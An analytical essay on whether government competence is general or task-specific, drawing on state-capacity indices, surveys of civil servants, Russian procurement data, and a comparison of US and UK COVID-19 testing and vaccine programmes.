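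Kaufmann and Kraay checked for errors that raters share by comparing the ratings of four commercial companies, including the Economist Intelligence Unit and S&P Global, with two surveys of business managers. If the companies were copying one another or making the same mistakes, their ratings should agree more with one another than with the managers' answers. For five of the six indicators, they did not. The companies' ratings had also not grown more alike since 2005. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive".

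The test is better evidence against copying than against a halo effect. Business managers read the same news as professional raters, and a manager in a prosperous country may also think too well of its courts and police. If both groups share the same impression, comparing them will not reveal it. The test also compared different raters' opinions of the same quality, but the halo effect matters here because it links opinions about different qualities.

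Some of Hanson and Sigman's indicators are experts' opinions and others come from records, counts or checklists, so comparing the two groups provides another check. The 11 expert ratings have an average correlation of 0.72 with overall capacity. The average for the other 10 is 0.54 if the negative sign on trade taxes is ignored, or 0.64 without the numbers of soldiers and police, which may be poor measures of ability. A moderate halo effect would produce about this difference, but expert ratings may also measure ability better than crude counts do.

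But a halo effect can't explain the whole pattern. The indicator with the highest correlation, the quality of the statistical system, comes from a checklist of 25 criteria, such as whether a country has held a recent agricultural census. The returned letters support the same conclusion. States do differ in general administrative ability, but a forecaster who relies on expert ratings will probably overestimate how uniform that ability is across tasks.

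### More than one dimension

Hanson and Sigman's failure to find a second dimension is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it seems. A two-dimensional model may fail to converge because there is only one dimension or because the data have too many gaps. In models with several dimensions, different sets of dimensions can also fit the same data equally well, much as a map's grid lines can be drawn at any angle. Simulations that arrive at different sets will disagree even if the data contain two real dimensions.

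When Hanson and Sigman applied a more traditional method to data from 1995 to 2015, specifying three factors in advance, the indicators did partly separate. The quality of budgeting, the statistical system, public administration and taxation mostly went with one factor. Control of territory, the monopoly on force, and law and order went with another. Military spending and the number of soldiers went with a third. They emphasise that these factors do not match the three abilities they started with, since taxation and administration stayed together while control of territory split from military size. This is a good argument against their original three categories, but not against there being several dimensions.

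The third factor may be little more than a measure of military spending per person, because it reproduces those figures almost exactly. The split between administration and control of territory is more interesting. A state may be able to prevent armed rebellion throughout its territory and still have poor officials.

Belarus seems to be good at some tasks of government and bad at others. On scales converted to run from 0 for the weakest states to 1 for the strongest, it scored 0.84 in 2009 on the State Fragility Index, which gives considerable weight to war and political violence, but only 0.16 on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which many researchers also use as a measure of state capacity. Such large exceptions exist despite a very strong general pattern. Across these two indexes and five other common measures of capacity, a single dimension accounts for about 87% of the variation. Scores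 differ least between measures for the strongest and weakest states, such as Denmark and Somalia, and most for those in the middle.

Hendrix (2010), in *Measuring state capacity*, analysed 15 measures and also found a small number of dimensions, with three factors accounting for over 90% of the variation. The first reflected the quality of the bureaucracy and administration. The second, which he called rentier-autocraticness, and the third, neopatrimoniality (rule through personal ties and favours), cut across the usual categories of capacity. Hanson and Sigman object that earlier studies of this kind, including Hendrix's, used data on things like fuel exports and regime type. If those data describe a country's economy or politics rather than its competence, some of the extra factors are not separate kinds of competence.

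The number of dimensions therefore depends heavily on which indicators researchers include. Indicators of administration alone tend to produce one factor, and adding indicators of armies, oil and elections produces more. None of these studies included enough unusual tasks, such as running a vaccine programme or regulating a new technology, to show whether such tasks form separate dimensions.

The political scientist Matthew Kocher goes further and doubts that a general capacity explains anything. In *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* (2010), he argues that a capacity is always a capacity to do something in particular. It makes sense to ask whether someone can solve equations or play basketball, but not about their capacity in general. He also thinks explanations based on state capacity are often circular. In his view, saying that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan because the state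 lacked capacity means only that it broke out because the state was unable to prevent it.

Kocher also sees no reason to assume that a state that is "strong" in one sense is strong in the others. The socialist states of the twentieth century were generally poorer than the advanced industrial countries, but their security forces were at least as powerful, and the quality of their bureaucracies varied. Advanced industrial countries are similar in wealth and professional administration but differ greatly in how centralised they are.

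His charge of circularity is fair when people infer a state's capacity from the event they want to explain. It doesn't apply to the letters, because Hanson and Sigman estimated capacity from taxes, censuses and other indicators, then used that estimate to predict something else. Their results also partly contradict his claim that there is no reason to expect the parts of capacity to go together, at least for administration and taxation. The claim holds up better for armies and police forces, whose size is only weakly related to the other parts.

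### Comparing rich countries with one another

Most of these correlations come from samples that include both Norway and Somalia. When a state collapses in a civil war, it may lose its tax revenue, its control of territory and its ability to hold a census all at once. Somalia, Libya and Syria were among the countries whose capacity fell most between 1975 and 2015. Cases like these make different state abilities look closely connected, but they do little to explain why one stable, prosperous country handles a problem better than another.

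Much of the difference in government capacity between countries goes with income. Hanson and Sigman's measure of capacity correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head, so the two share about 62% of their variation. Rich governments can afford better tax offices, better laboratories and better-trained officials, which would make performance at many tasks rise together even if each task needed a different skill. Capacity probably raises income too, since countries with higher capacity in 1960 had higher incomes in 2010 than their 1960 incomes would predict. The letters also show that capacity is more than wealth. A forecaster comparing the United States with Germany can't rely on the part of the correlation between tasks that comes from the gap between rich and poor countries, because both are rich.

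The one-factor model shows how much this could matter. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.7 in the world as a whole, so that any two tasks correlate at 0.49. Suppose also that the standard deviation of general competence is half as large among rich countries as in the whole world, while the parts specific to each task vary just as much. The variance due to general competence then falls from 0.49 to a quarter of that, about 0.12, while the specific variance stays at 0.51. The correlation between two tasks among rich countries is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.51), or about 0.19.

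General competence matters as much in this example as it did before, and improving it would help a rich country at every task. But rich countries are more alike in general competence, so it explains less of the difference in their results, and the agency, law or policy involved in each task explains more. With a correlation of 0.19, a country one standard deviation below the rich-country average at one task would have about a 42% chance of being above that average at another.

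Errors in the scores make rich countries even harder to compare. An error that hardly matters when comparing Denmark with Somalia can easily reverse the order of Denmark and Sweden. Jiang and colleagues report that the World Bank's margins of error in 2024 were too wide to reliably separate almost 40% of all pairs of countries.

The International Civil Service Effectiveness Index (InCiSE 2019) offers a rough test. It scored 38 mostly rich countries on 12 aspects of government work, including tax administration, procurement, regulation and digital services. Hanson and Sigman estimate state capacity for all of these countries except Iceland. Across the other 37, the rank correlation between estimated capacity in 2010 and overall InCiSE score is 0.75. Among the 18 countries with the highest estimated capacity, from Denmark down to Spain, it falls to 0.35.

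The correlation falls, as the arithmetic predicts, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. With so few countries, the true correlation in the top group could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The two rankings are also nine years apart, which may lower the correlation. But each ranking averages many aspects of government, which tends to raise it, so the link between two single tasks could well be weaker than 0.35.

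Some countries rank very differently on the two measures. Britain is 15th of the 37 in capacity but first in InCiSE, while Belgium is fifth in capacity but 18th in InCiSE. Mexico is last in capacity but 21st in InCiSE, ahead of Japan and Italy. Some of these differences must come from the choice of indicators. InCiSE concentrates on the central civil service, and a country could have a modern civil service while large parts of its territory have violence that the civil service does little to control.

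Countries' rankings within the index also vary by task. In the 2017 edition, which covered 31 countries, Estonia came first in tax administration and Mexico in regulation, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank that helped produce the index. In the 2019 edition, the Netherlands came eighth overall but first in crisis and risk management. InCiSE notes that the top three scores for crisis management were very close and that many countries did well on some of the questions. The assessment covered preparations for emergencies in general and was published months before the COVID-19 pandemic.

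## How much does competence vary inside a single government?

Most governments contain agencies of very different quality. One ministry may promote officials for good work while another promotes them for their party contacts, and two public hospitals may pay very different prices for the same medicine under the same law. On several measures, agencies within a country differ from one another more than countries do. A country's overall record can therefore summarize its government fairly but still be a poor guide to the agency that has to handle a particular problem.

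### Thirty agencies in three countries

Gingerich (2013), in *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem*, surveyed 2,859 public employees in 30 agencies in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile. He chose these countries because their bureaucracies have such different reputations, with Chile's long considered the best of the three and Bolivia's the worst. If national reputation is a good guide to individual agencies, it should be a good guide in these countries.

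The employees described how their agencies worked, for example whether promotion depended on merit. Gingerich split the variation in their answers into differences between countries, between agencies in the same country, and between individuals in the same agency. The differences between countries would be large if answers were similar across agencies within Chile and within Bolivia but differed between the two countries. The differences between agencies would be large if each country had some agencies that promoted on merit and others that didn't.

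| Subject of the question | Spread between agencies | Spread between countries | Implied correlation between two agencies in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion by merit | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Political hiring | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Party leaders' power to punish staff | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The correlations in the last column come from the one-factor model, with agencies in place of domains and the two spreads treated as standard deviations. For promotion by merit, the implied correlation is so low that knowing how one Bolivian agency promotes its staff would barely help predict how another does. For party leaders' power to punish staff, one agency would be an excellent guide to the rest. A likely reason for the exception is that this power depends on the party system and national employment law, which are the same for every agency in a country, while agency heads have some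 freedom in whom they promote.

Three countries are too few to measure the spread between countries precisely. With three random draws from a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. But Gingerich deliberately chose countries with very different reputations, which should have made the spread between them larger than among three typical countries. His survey is good evidence that agencies within a country differ widely in how they treat their staff, and weaker evidence about the exact ratios. It also measures working practices as employees see them, and good practices, such as promoting the best people, may not produce good results, such as well-built roads.

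### When one agency decides the outcome

Researchers often use a country's average capacity to explain a specific result, such as the state of its roads. Gingerich objects that some agencies matter much more than others for any given result. Roads depend mainly on the transport ministry, whose capacity can be written as:

capacity of the transport ministry = national average + the ministry's deviation from that average

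A country's average is a good substitute for its transport ministry's own capacity only if ministries' deviations from their national averages are small compared with the differences between those averages. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation twice that of the averages. The variances are then in a ratio of 4 to 1, so national averages account for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in transport ministries' capacity, a correlation of 0.45. If two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of the national averages, the country with the higher average has only a 64% chance of having the better transport ministry.

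When Gingerich used his survey to compare agencies that did the same job in different countries, the countries' reputations were not a very good guide to how the agencies differed.

The error is worse if the deviations follow a pattern. For example, a poor government might put most of its trained economists in the finance ministry, while a rich government can afford them in every ministry. The national average would then understate the competence of the poor country's finance ministry and overstate that of its other ministries.

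### Pockets of effectiveness

Some agencies perform far better than the government around them. Development scholars call these pockets of effectiveness. In *Patchwork Leviathan*, the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell attributes them to how states distribute scarce resources. A weak state has too few skilled people, too little money and too few officials used to working by impersonal rules to run a good bureaucracy everywhere. If it spreads these resources across the government, no office gets enough to change how it works, but if enough are concentrated in one office, that office can become effective while its neighbours stay the same.

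McDonnell's main evidence comes from Ghana, where she did almost two years of fieldwork, according to Notre Dame Research's *On the ground in Ghana*. Staff in the effective offices worked much like officials in a well-run bureaucracy, but they couldn't take that way of working for granted. In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2016), an earlier paper on Ghana, she describes it as a project that needs "heroic commitment", because these offices sit among institutions that run on patronage. This helps explain why concentration matters. A single conscientious official in a careless office can achieve little and may give up, but a group can train newcomers and help one another refuse favours.

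McDonnell's other cases include offices in modern Nigeria and in mid-twentieth-century Kenya and Brazil. An article of hers that the Kellogg Institute summarises adds the nineteenth-century United States and early twentieth-century China, so the pattern isn't limited to Africa or to recent times. These cases show that a government with a low national average can still contain excellent agencies, but they can't show how common such agencies are, because she deliberately looked for them.

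Where pockets of effectiveness arise and how long they last depends heavily on politics. This is the main theme of *Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-building and Development in Africa* (2023), a collection of studies on Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia edited by the development scholar Sam Hickey. Many of its examples are finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities. Rulers need these agencies to pay their soldiers and supporters and to borrow abroad, so they have a reason to protect the agencies from patronage. Foreign lenders often help with money and training.

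This protection can end when a ruler's needs change. Uganda's finance ministry had a strong reputation in the 1990s but declined later, as President Museveni needed more public money to hold his coalition together. An agency's good record is therefore most reliable as a guide to its performance while the political conditions that produced it last. A good central bank is also weak evidence of a good health ministry in the same government if the president protects only the bank.

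### A gradual slope

For *Civil service management in developing countries*, Meyer-Sahling, Schuster and Mikkelsen (2018) surveyed 23,000 civil servants in ten countries, from Estonia and Chile to Malawi and Nepal. They ranked several hundred institutions by job satisfaction and by how motivated staff were to serve the public. A few institutions stood out at the top and bottom, but most were spread gradually in between. The idea of pockets suggests a sharper division, between a few excellent agencies and a mediocre majority.

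This doesn't refute McDonnell, because contented staff aren't necessarily effective, and a ministry's average can hide one excellent division. But it does make it risky to sort agencies into good and bad. Most are somewhere in the middle, where a forecaster can learn less from their records.

Chile had the most satisfied civil servants of the ten countries, but in six of the others the average civil servant was more satisfied than staff at the least satisfied Chilean institution. This contrast partly reflects the choice of an extreme case. The survey covered eleven Chilean institutions, and the lowest of eleven random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. A fairer test compares typical differences, as Gingerich did.

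An institution could also do well on one measure and badly on another. Chile's civil service agency was among the top three Chilean institutions for the share of staff who wanted to stay in the public sector, but among the bottom three for how well staff thought they performed. Across individual civil servants in all ten countries, good attitudes were only weakly related to each other. Motivation to work hard had a correlation of 0.32 with self-assessed performance and 0.08 with wanting to stay in the public sector. Brief survey questions measure attitudes imprecisely, so the true correlations are probably higher, but they would have to be several times higher to suggest one general quality.

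Closely related practices were much more strongly correlated. Civil servants who said that political connections had helped them get their first job usually said the same about promotion (a correlation of 0.79) and pay rises (0.73). Some of this agreement comes from asking the same person similar questions. But we would also expect it if competence, like intelligence, has narrower factors besides the general one.

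Some practices still differed greatly between countries. The share of civil servants who said political connections had at least some importance in their careers ranged from about 5% in Estonia to about 40% in Kosovo. Meyer-Sahling and colleagues warn that their samples may not be representative, and in five of the countries they found respondents through informal quotas and referrals, so comparisons between countries are only suggestive. GI ACE, an anti-corruption research programme, nevertheless concludes that corruption and management quality differ more between institutions than between countries.

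Researchers now have far more data of this kind. *The Global Survey of Public Servants* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the largest collection, with answers from 1.3 million public servants in 1,300 institutions and 23 countries. When researchers pool surveys from several countries, country accounts for more of the variation in motivation and job satisfaction, while the organisation and unit account for more of the variation in the quality of leadership and in how clearly staff understand their goals. Some of the differences between countries may come from differences in the questionnaires.

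This is roughly the pattern in Gingerich's three results. National laws, pay scales and culture affect every agency in a country, whereas the quality of a manager affects one office. If success at a task depends mostly on good management, the agency's record should be more informative than the country's.

### Sixteen million purchases in Russia

All these surveys measure attitudes and practices. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) measured a result, the prices Russian public bodies paid for ordinary goods between 2011 and 2016. One federal law governed the purchases, and the buyers' main duty under it was to get the specified item at the lowest possible price. Best and colleagues used the contract texts to sort 16 million purchases into narrow categories, so they could compare prices for the same kind of item.

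Each purchase involved an organisation, such as a school or hospital, that needed the goods, and an official who managed the auction. The average official worked with 5.2 organisations and the average organisation with 4.8 officials, which made it possible to separate their effects. If a hospital and the other organisations that use a certain official all pay less when that official handles their orders, the saving probably comes from the official.

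Best and colleagues found 65,000 cases in which an organisation changed officials. Replacing an official in the worst quarter with one in the best reduced prices by 18% on average. Prices changed when the new official took over, not before, and changes in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount. This makes it unlikely that good officials were just joining organisations that were already improving.

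Best and colleagues attribute 39% of the variation in prices, measured by the standard deviation, to officials and organisations, about half to each. The combined effects of officials and organisations have a standard deviation of 0.49, which is 38% of the 1.28 for the prices themselves (both in logarithms). Their share of the variance, which is comparable with the shares in the one-factor model, is only about 15%. Another of the paper's methods puts the standard deviation of the combined effects at 0.66, which would make that share about 27%. Most of the variation in prices therefore has other causes, such as differences between suppliers or between goods in the same category.

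Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the level of the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12%, or $10 billion a year. Results under the same law varied widely depending on who applied it, and regional differences in corruption explained little of the variation.

Officials who paid low prices also tended to have fewer problems with their contracts, such as delays, cost overruns and complaints. The correlation was 0.43 for officials and 0.48 for organisations. This is evidence of some general competence at purchasing, and against the worry that officials got low prices by neglecting everything else. But price and contract quality are two aspects of the same purchase, and both correlations are slightly below the 0.51 that Hanson and Sigman's figures imply for tax revenue and law and order across countries. General quality probably varies much less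 among the offices of one government than between countries as different as Norway and Somalia.

Good officials also tended to work with good organisations (a correlation of 0.31), which is a mild form of the clustering that McDonnell describes.

A policy's success also depended on who carried it out. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers of certain goods by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they offered foreign products. Prices fell by 12% for the least effective quarter of buyers but by only 0.7% for the most effective quarter, and they rose for some of the very best buyers. Best and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of bidders, because ineffective buyers had attracted few, so the rule encouraged local firms to take part, while effective buyers already had plenty of competition. The small average effect would therefore have been a poor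 guide to what the policy did in any particular office.

### Ratings of American agencies

Competence also varies within the governments of rich democracies. In *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (2018), the political scientists Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis used a 2014 survey of senior federal officials to estimate how skilled the workforces of American agencies were. Even after adjusting for some officials rating more harshly than others, they found considerable differences between agencies.

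A country's reputation can't explain these differences, since all the agencies belong to the same country, but an agency's own reputation might. Officials who have never worked with NASA know about the Moon landings, and many people trusted the CDC before its test kits failed. Skill is also only one part of competence. An agency with excellent staff can perform badly if Congress gives it too little money or conflicting instructions.

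### Why country averages line up anyway

Wide differences between agencies are compatible with the single dimension that Hanson and Sigman found across countries. Capacity accounts for only about 44% of the variation in tax revenue in their data, so a country can score high on the general dimension and still have a weak tax office.

Averaging also hides differences between agencies. In the transport example, where agencies' deviations had twice the standard deviation of national averages, the capacities of two agencies in the same country would correlate at only 0.2. If two researchers each scored every country by the average of 30 randomly chosen agencies, with no agencies in common, most of the deviations would cancel out and the two sets of country scores would correlate at 0.88. Country scores can therefore look close to one-dimensional even when the capacities of individual agencies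 are mostly separate.

Many measures of state capacity are averages of this sort. An expert who rates the quality of a country's bureaucracy is summing up hundreds of offices, whereas a count of censuses depends mainly on one office. This is a second reason, besides the halo effect, why Hanson and Sigman's expert ratings correlate more strongly with overall capacity than their other indicators do.

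The result also depends on which countries are included. Gingerich compared three functioning South American governments, and adding a collapsed state such as Somalia would have increased the spread between countries without making Bolivia's agencies any more alike.

*Marketplace of indicators* (Kołczyńska and Bürkner, 2021) found that measures of the rule of law mostly agree about which countries score high or low but often disagree about how a given country has changed. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about using such scores to judge whether the American government has become more or less competent since the pandemic.

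The best evidence about an established agency is usually its own record on similar work, provided that its leaders, staff and political protection have not changed much. A new agency has no such record, so forecasters must rely on the national average, which accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the transport example, or on what they know about the people who will run the agency and the rules it will work under.

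## How did governments succeed at COVID-19 vaccines while failing at testing?

In January 2020, a forecaster looking at the CDC's record would have expected it to succeed at testing. The agency had usually developed the country's first test for a new disease, and public health laboratories nationwide were ready to use it. Yet the CDC's COVID-19 test failed, while Operation Warp Speed, a new programme with no record, succeeded with vaccines. The same president and health secretary were in office throughout 2020.

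### The faulty test kits

The testing failure had a lot to do with which CDC laboratory developed the test. The agency's influenza laboratory produces a flu test every year and has written procedures for making and checking it. The COVID-19 test fell to a laboratory for other respiratory viruses. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, found that this laboratory had two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for making test kits. On 15 January its lead scientist told managers the work would need about 20 more people. About 13 came, some of them part-time, so the lead scientist had to take part in every step while also managing the project. Colleagues remembered the scientist pleading with other parts of the CDC for help.

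The CDC was short of laboratory space too. It had no sample of the virus, so it needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked, and outside manufacturers could not start making any for at least two weeks. A second CDC laboratory therefore made the material while also making the test's ingredients. It normally kept these jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can ruin a test. The laboratory used separate rooms and machines to reduce the risk.

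The CDC then sent out kits before it had finished quality control. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal review obtained by NPR showed that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and released it anyway. The exact cause of the fault is still uncertain. An official from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, inspected the CDC's laboratories and blamed contamination during manufacturing. The CDC could not determine from its own analysis whether the cause was contamination or an error in the process.

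The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) dates the main events. The FDA authorised the test on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application. On 10 February the CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories had a problem with one component, and two days later the number had risen to 26. By 21 February only seven public health laboratories were using the test. On 26 February the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the component that had caused most of the problems.

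That was 16 days after the first reports. Production then grew quickly, and manufacturers had released more than ten million of the CDC's tests by the third week of March. The CDC had a working test within two months of China publishing the virus's genome, which the agency says was faster than for earlier diseases. The agency did fairly well by its own past standards, but the virus was spreading too fast for that to be enough.

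### The rules on other laboratories' tests

The fault would have done less harm if other laboratories had been using their own tests. In an emergency the FDA can authorise a product on weaker evidence than usual, and in February 2020 it expected laboratories to get this authorisation before they tested patients. Private developers had been talking to the FDA since January, but the CDC's test was the only authorised one until 29 February.

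For much of that time the FDA didn't know how little testing was going on. It dealt with test developers, not the laboratories that used the tests, and it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing. Press reports suggested otherwise, and when the FDA asked on 21 February, the CDC reported that only seven were, but said that these laboratories and the CDC's own in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories urged the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Many laboratories had not realised that they could apply for authorisation.

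On 29 February, the FDA began allowing qualified laboratories to start testing once they had validated their test and notified the agency, provided that they applied for authorisation within 15 business days. Seven laboratories had notified the FDA within a week, 65 by late March, and 245 by 11 May.

Judging by these numbers, the old rule had held many laboratories back, but it was not the only obstacle. Developers also needed patient samples or other viral material to check their tests, and most had little access to any until mid- to late March. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to get such material said that getting it was at least somewhat challenging. If the FDA had dropped the rule at the start of February, some laboratories could have begun testing at once, but others would still have been waiting for samples.

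The FDA soon made the opposite mistake. On 16 March it allowed developers to sell antibody tests, which detect past infections, without ever applying for authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some of them poor, and in May the agency began requiring their manufacturers to apply. Excessive caution can explain the FDA's conduct in February but not in March. GAO later recommended that the FDA adopt a policy defining when it will let companies use unauthorised tests, as MedTech Dive reported.

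### Three examples of government incompetence

The pessimists' argument about AI relies heavily on evidence from the early months of the pandemic. Their three examples of federal failure come from *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) by the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res.

His claim that the government banned private testing is roughly right for February 2020. The FDA issued no outright ban, and any laboratory could apply for authorisation, but for 25 days the agency's rules kept private laboratories from using their own tests on patients. The claim is wrong about the federal response as a whole, because from March the government relied heavily on private laboratories and manufacturers, and it regulated antibody tests too little.

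He is also right that officials warned the public not to use protective equipment, at least masks in the first weeks. At the end of February, the surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, partly to save them for health workers. The CDC began recommending cloth face coverings for the public in early April. His claim that the government confiscated states' equipment is harder to establish. The governor of Massachusetts complained that three million of his state's masks had been confiscated at the port of New York, but FEMA, the federal disaster agency, denied seizing supplies from states.

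A bigger problem is that all three of Soares's examples come from the first few months of the pandemic, though he was writing in July 2022, a year and a half after the first vaccinations. They show that the government failed badly at several urgent tasks. Adding the vaccines would have shown a mixed record, which supports a much weaker forecast about AI.

### How Warp Speed worked

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense, announced on 15 May 2020. HHS had already begun funding three companies' vaccines in March and April. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that by November the government had awarded six companies an estimated $12.8 billion for development, manufacturing and an initial 600 million doses. The six vaccines used three different technologies, so the programme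 did not depend on any one technology working.

Funding several candidates greatly improved the odds. If each of the six vaccines had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%. The real chances were not fully independent, since all six vaccines targeted the same virus and competed for some of the same supplies. But the CDC's test had no authorised alternative in February. A government equally good at developing any single vaccine or test could still do far better at vaccines, because it backed six of them and relied on one test.

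This insurance was expensive. By late March 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines, those from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen. The first production agreements with the other three companies, AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, were worth $4.6 billion, more than half of the $8.75 billion for all six.

The government also agreed to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, on terms that differed between companies. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and as Pfizer delivered the doses. Moderna needed money sooner, so it received $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development. In August the government gave it a $1.2 billion production contract, paid as Moderna reached agreed milestones. The contract offered an extra $3 per dose if the vaccine was authorised by the end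 of January 2021, a deadline Moderna met. The government could have ended the contract if the vaccine had not been authorised.

Companies began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. Companies are normally reluctant to do this because they would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed, but the government took on much of that risk. Companies also combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, though GAO found that every company still collected initial safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials.

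Officials from both departments helped remove practical obstacles. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. Warp Speed asked for 16 defence staff to work in quality control at two plants until the operators could hire their own. By December 2020, officials had given 18 supply contracts legal priority over other customers' orders.

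The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's on 18 December and Janssen's on 27 February 2021. The first two were about 95% effective in trials, and companies developed them faster than any previous vaccine. The FDA used the same emergency power for these vaccines as for the tests, so that power can't explain why the vaccine effort went so much better than testing.

### Missed targets

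Warp Speed was much better at developing vaccines than at getting them into people's arms:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| First doses available by January 2021 | First vaccinations on 14 December 2020 |
| 300 million doses | 63.7 million released by 31 January 2021, and 226 million by 29 March |
| 20 million people vaccinated by the end of 2020 | About 2.8 million first doses given by 30 December |

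It is hard to judge whether Operation Warp Speed met its target of 300 million doses because the deadline was vague. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* promised the first doses by January 2021 but gave no clear deadline for the rest. In late March, companies were releasing about 24 million doses a week, and at that rate the total would have passed 300 million in about three more weeks.

The government set a clear deadline for its vaccination target and missed it by a wide margin. In late December, officials changed their pledge from vaccinating 20 million people to only making doses available, according to CBS News' *The COVID vaccine rollout is falling millions of doses short. Here's why*. Supply was not the main problem. By 30 December, the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but health workers had given only 23% of them, according to GAO's *Vaccine Distribution, Supply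 Chain, Testing Still Present Challenges in Federal Pandemic Response* (2021). Reporting delays of up to five days explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

General Gus Perna, Warp Speed's chief operating officer, blamed bad weather, the holidays and poor planning by the states (The Washington Times, 2020). Representatives of state and local officials instead told GAO that federal planners had worked mainly with the states, so some local health departments and hospitals did not know how many doses they would get or when. Many were also short of staff, because the same people were still tracing infections and treating patients. Before vaccinations began, the CDC had made about $340 million available to help states and other jurisdictions prepare, less than 3% of the value of the awards to vaccine companies.

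GAO recommended a national distribution plan in September 2020, but by January 2021 the government had not fully carried it out. On 12 January the health secretary urged states to offer vaccines to everyone over 65, a change many local officials had not prepared for.

The rollout improved quickly. By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and health workers had given 147.8 million of them, or 82%. Someone who called the rollout a failure at the end of December would probably have called it a success three months later. A new president had taken office in between, but supplies had also grown and local officials had gained experience, so the figures can't show how much the change of government contributed.

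The problems in December also make it less likely that vaccines went better than tests because the government learned from its early mistakes. It surely learned something, but in December, as in February, it failed to find out what local health workers needed, and in January 2021 the country still had no comprehensive national testing strategy.

### How much of the success was the government's?

Scientists had done much of the groundwork before the pandemic. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus that the immune system learns to recognise. In 2013 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop this technology, and government scientists later contributed to the COVID-19 vaccine. Some companies could also use data from earlier vaccines based on the same technologies.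 According to defence and health officials, most of the important intellectual property existed before Warp Speed provided any money.

Pfizer's vaccine offers a rough test of how much federal development funding mattered. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took none from Warp Speed, yet they won American authorisation a week before Moderna, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars. A large company with a strong partner could evidently develop a vaccine without the money. This does not show that Moderna could have, or that Pfizer would have moved as fast without a guaranteed buyer. Pfizer also had legal priority for scarce supplies, as did the other five companies.

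Without Warp Speed, the United States would probably still have had at least one good vaccine fairly soon, but with fewer doses in early 2021 and less protection against the failure of any one company. The government's main achievements were backing several companies, paying early and removing obstacles. These skills differ from those needed to develop a vaccine or run clinics.

The vaccines still count as a success for American institutions, even though companies deserve part of the credit. But because of the companies' role, the success is better evidence of how well the government will do when it pays capable companies to make something than of how well it will do when it has to regulate them.

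The United States also had private organisations capable of testing. Dozens of laboratories were able to run their own tests within weeks of the change in FDA policy. The government paid private vaccine developers to start early, but its rules and the shortage of samples delayed many of the laboratories. The contrast therefore has more to do with how the government used private expertise than with whether the country had any.

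### Britain's vaccines, tests and protective equipment

Britain had a similar mix of success and failure. Its Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary government unit created in 2020, supported promising vaccines and ordered doses before trials had finished. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, praised the taskforce's "excellent work" in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. She also credited the country's existing strength in clinical research, the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, an innovative medicines regulator, and cooperation with companies and universities.

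Britain's vaccine programme, unlike the American one, succeeded at delivery as well as development. Health services gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, and by June 2022 about 87% of people over 12 had received two doses, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. But the inquiry found that the scheme for compensating people seriously harmed by the vaccines needed urgent reform.

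Testing went much worse. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) covers the early months and the Test and Trace service, which the government set up to find infected people and their contacts and ask them to isolate. Britain had a reliable test by January 2020, but it lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely and had halted most community testing by March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Officials then had little information about how fast the virus was spreading. Even after testing expanded, many people told to isolate got too little money or practical help to do so. In 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that Test and Trace had not achieved its main objective of helping to break chains of transmission, despite a budget of £37 billion over two years.

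Early COVID-19 testing failed in the United States because laboratories had to wait for a working test. Britain had a working test but too few coordinated laboratories to run it. A general lack of competence could explain both failures, but so could two unrelated gaps in preparation.

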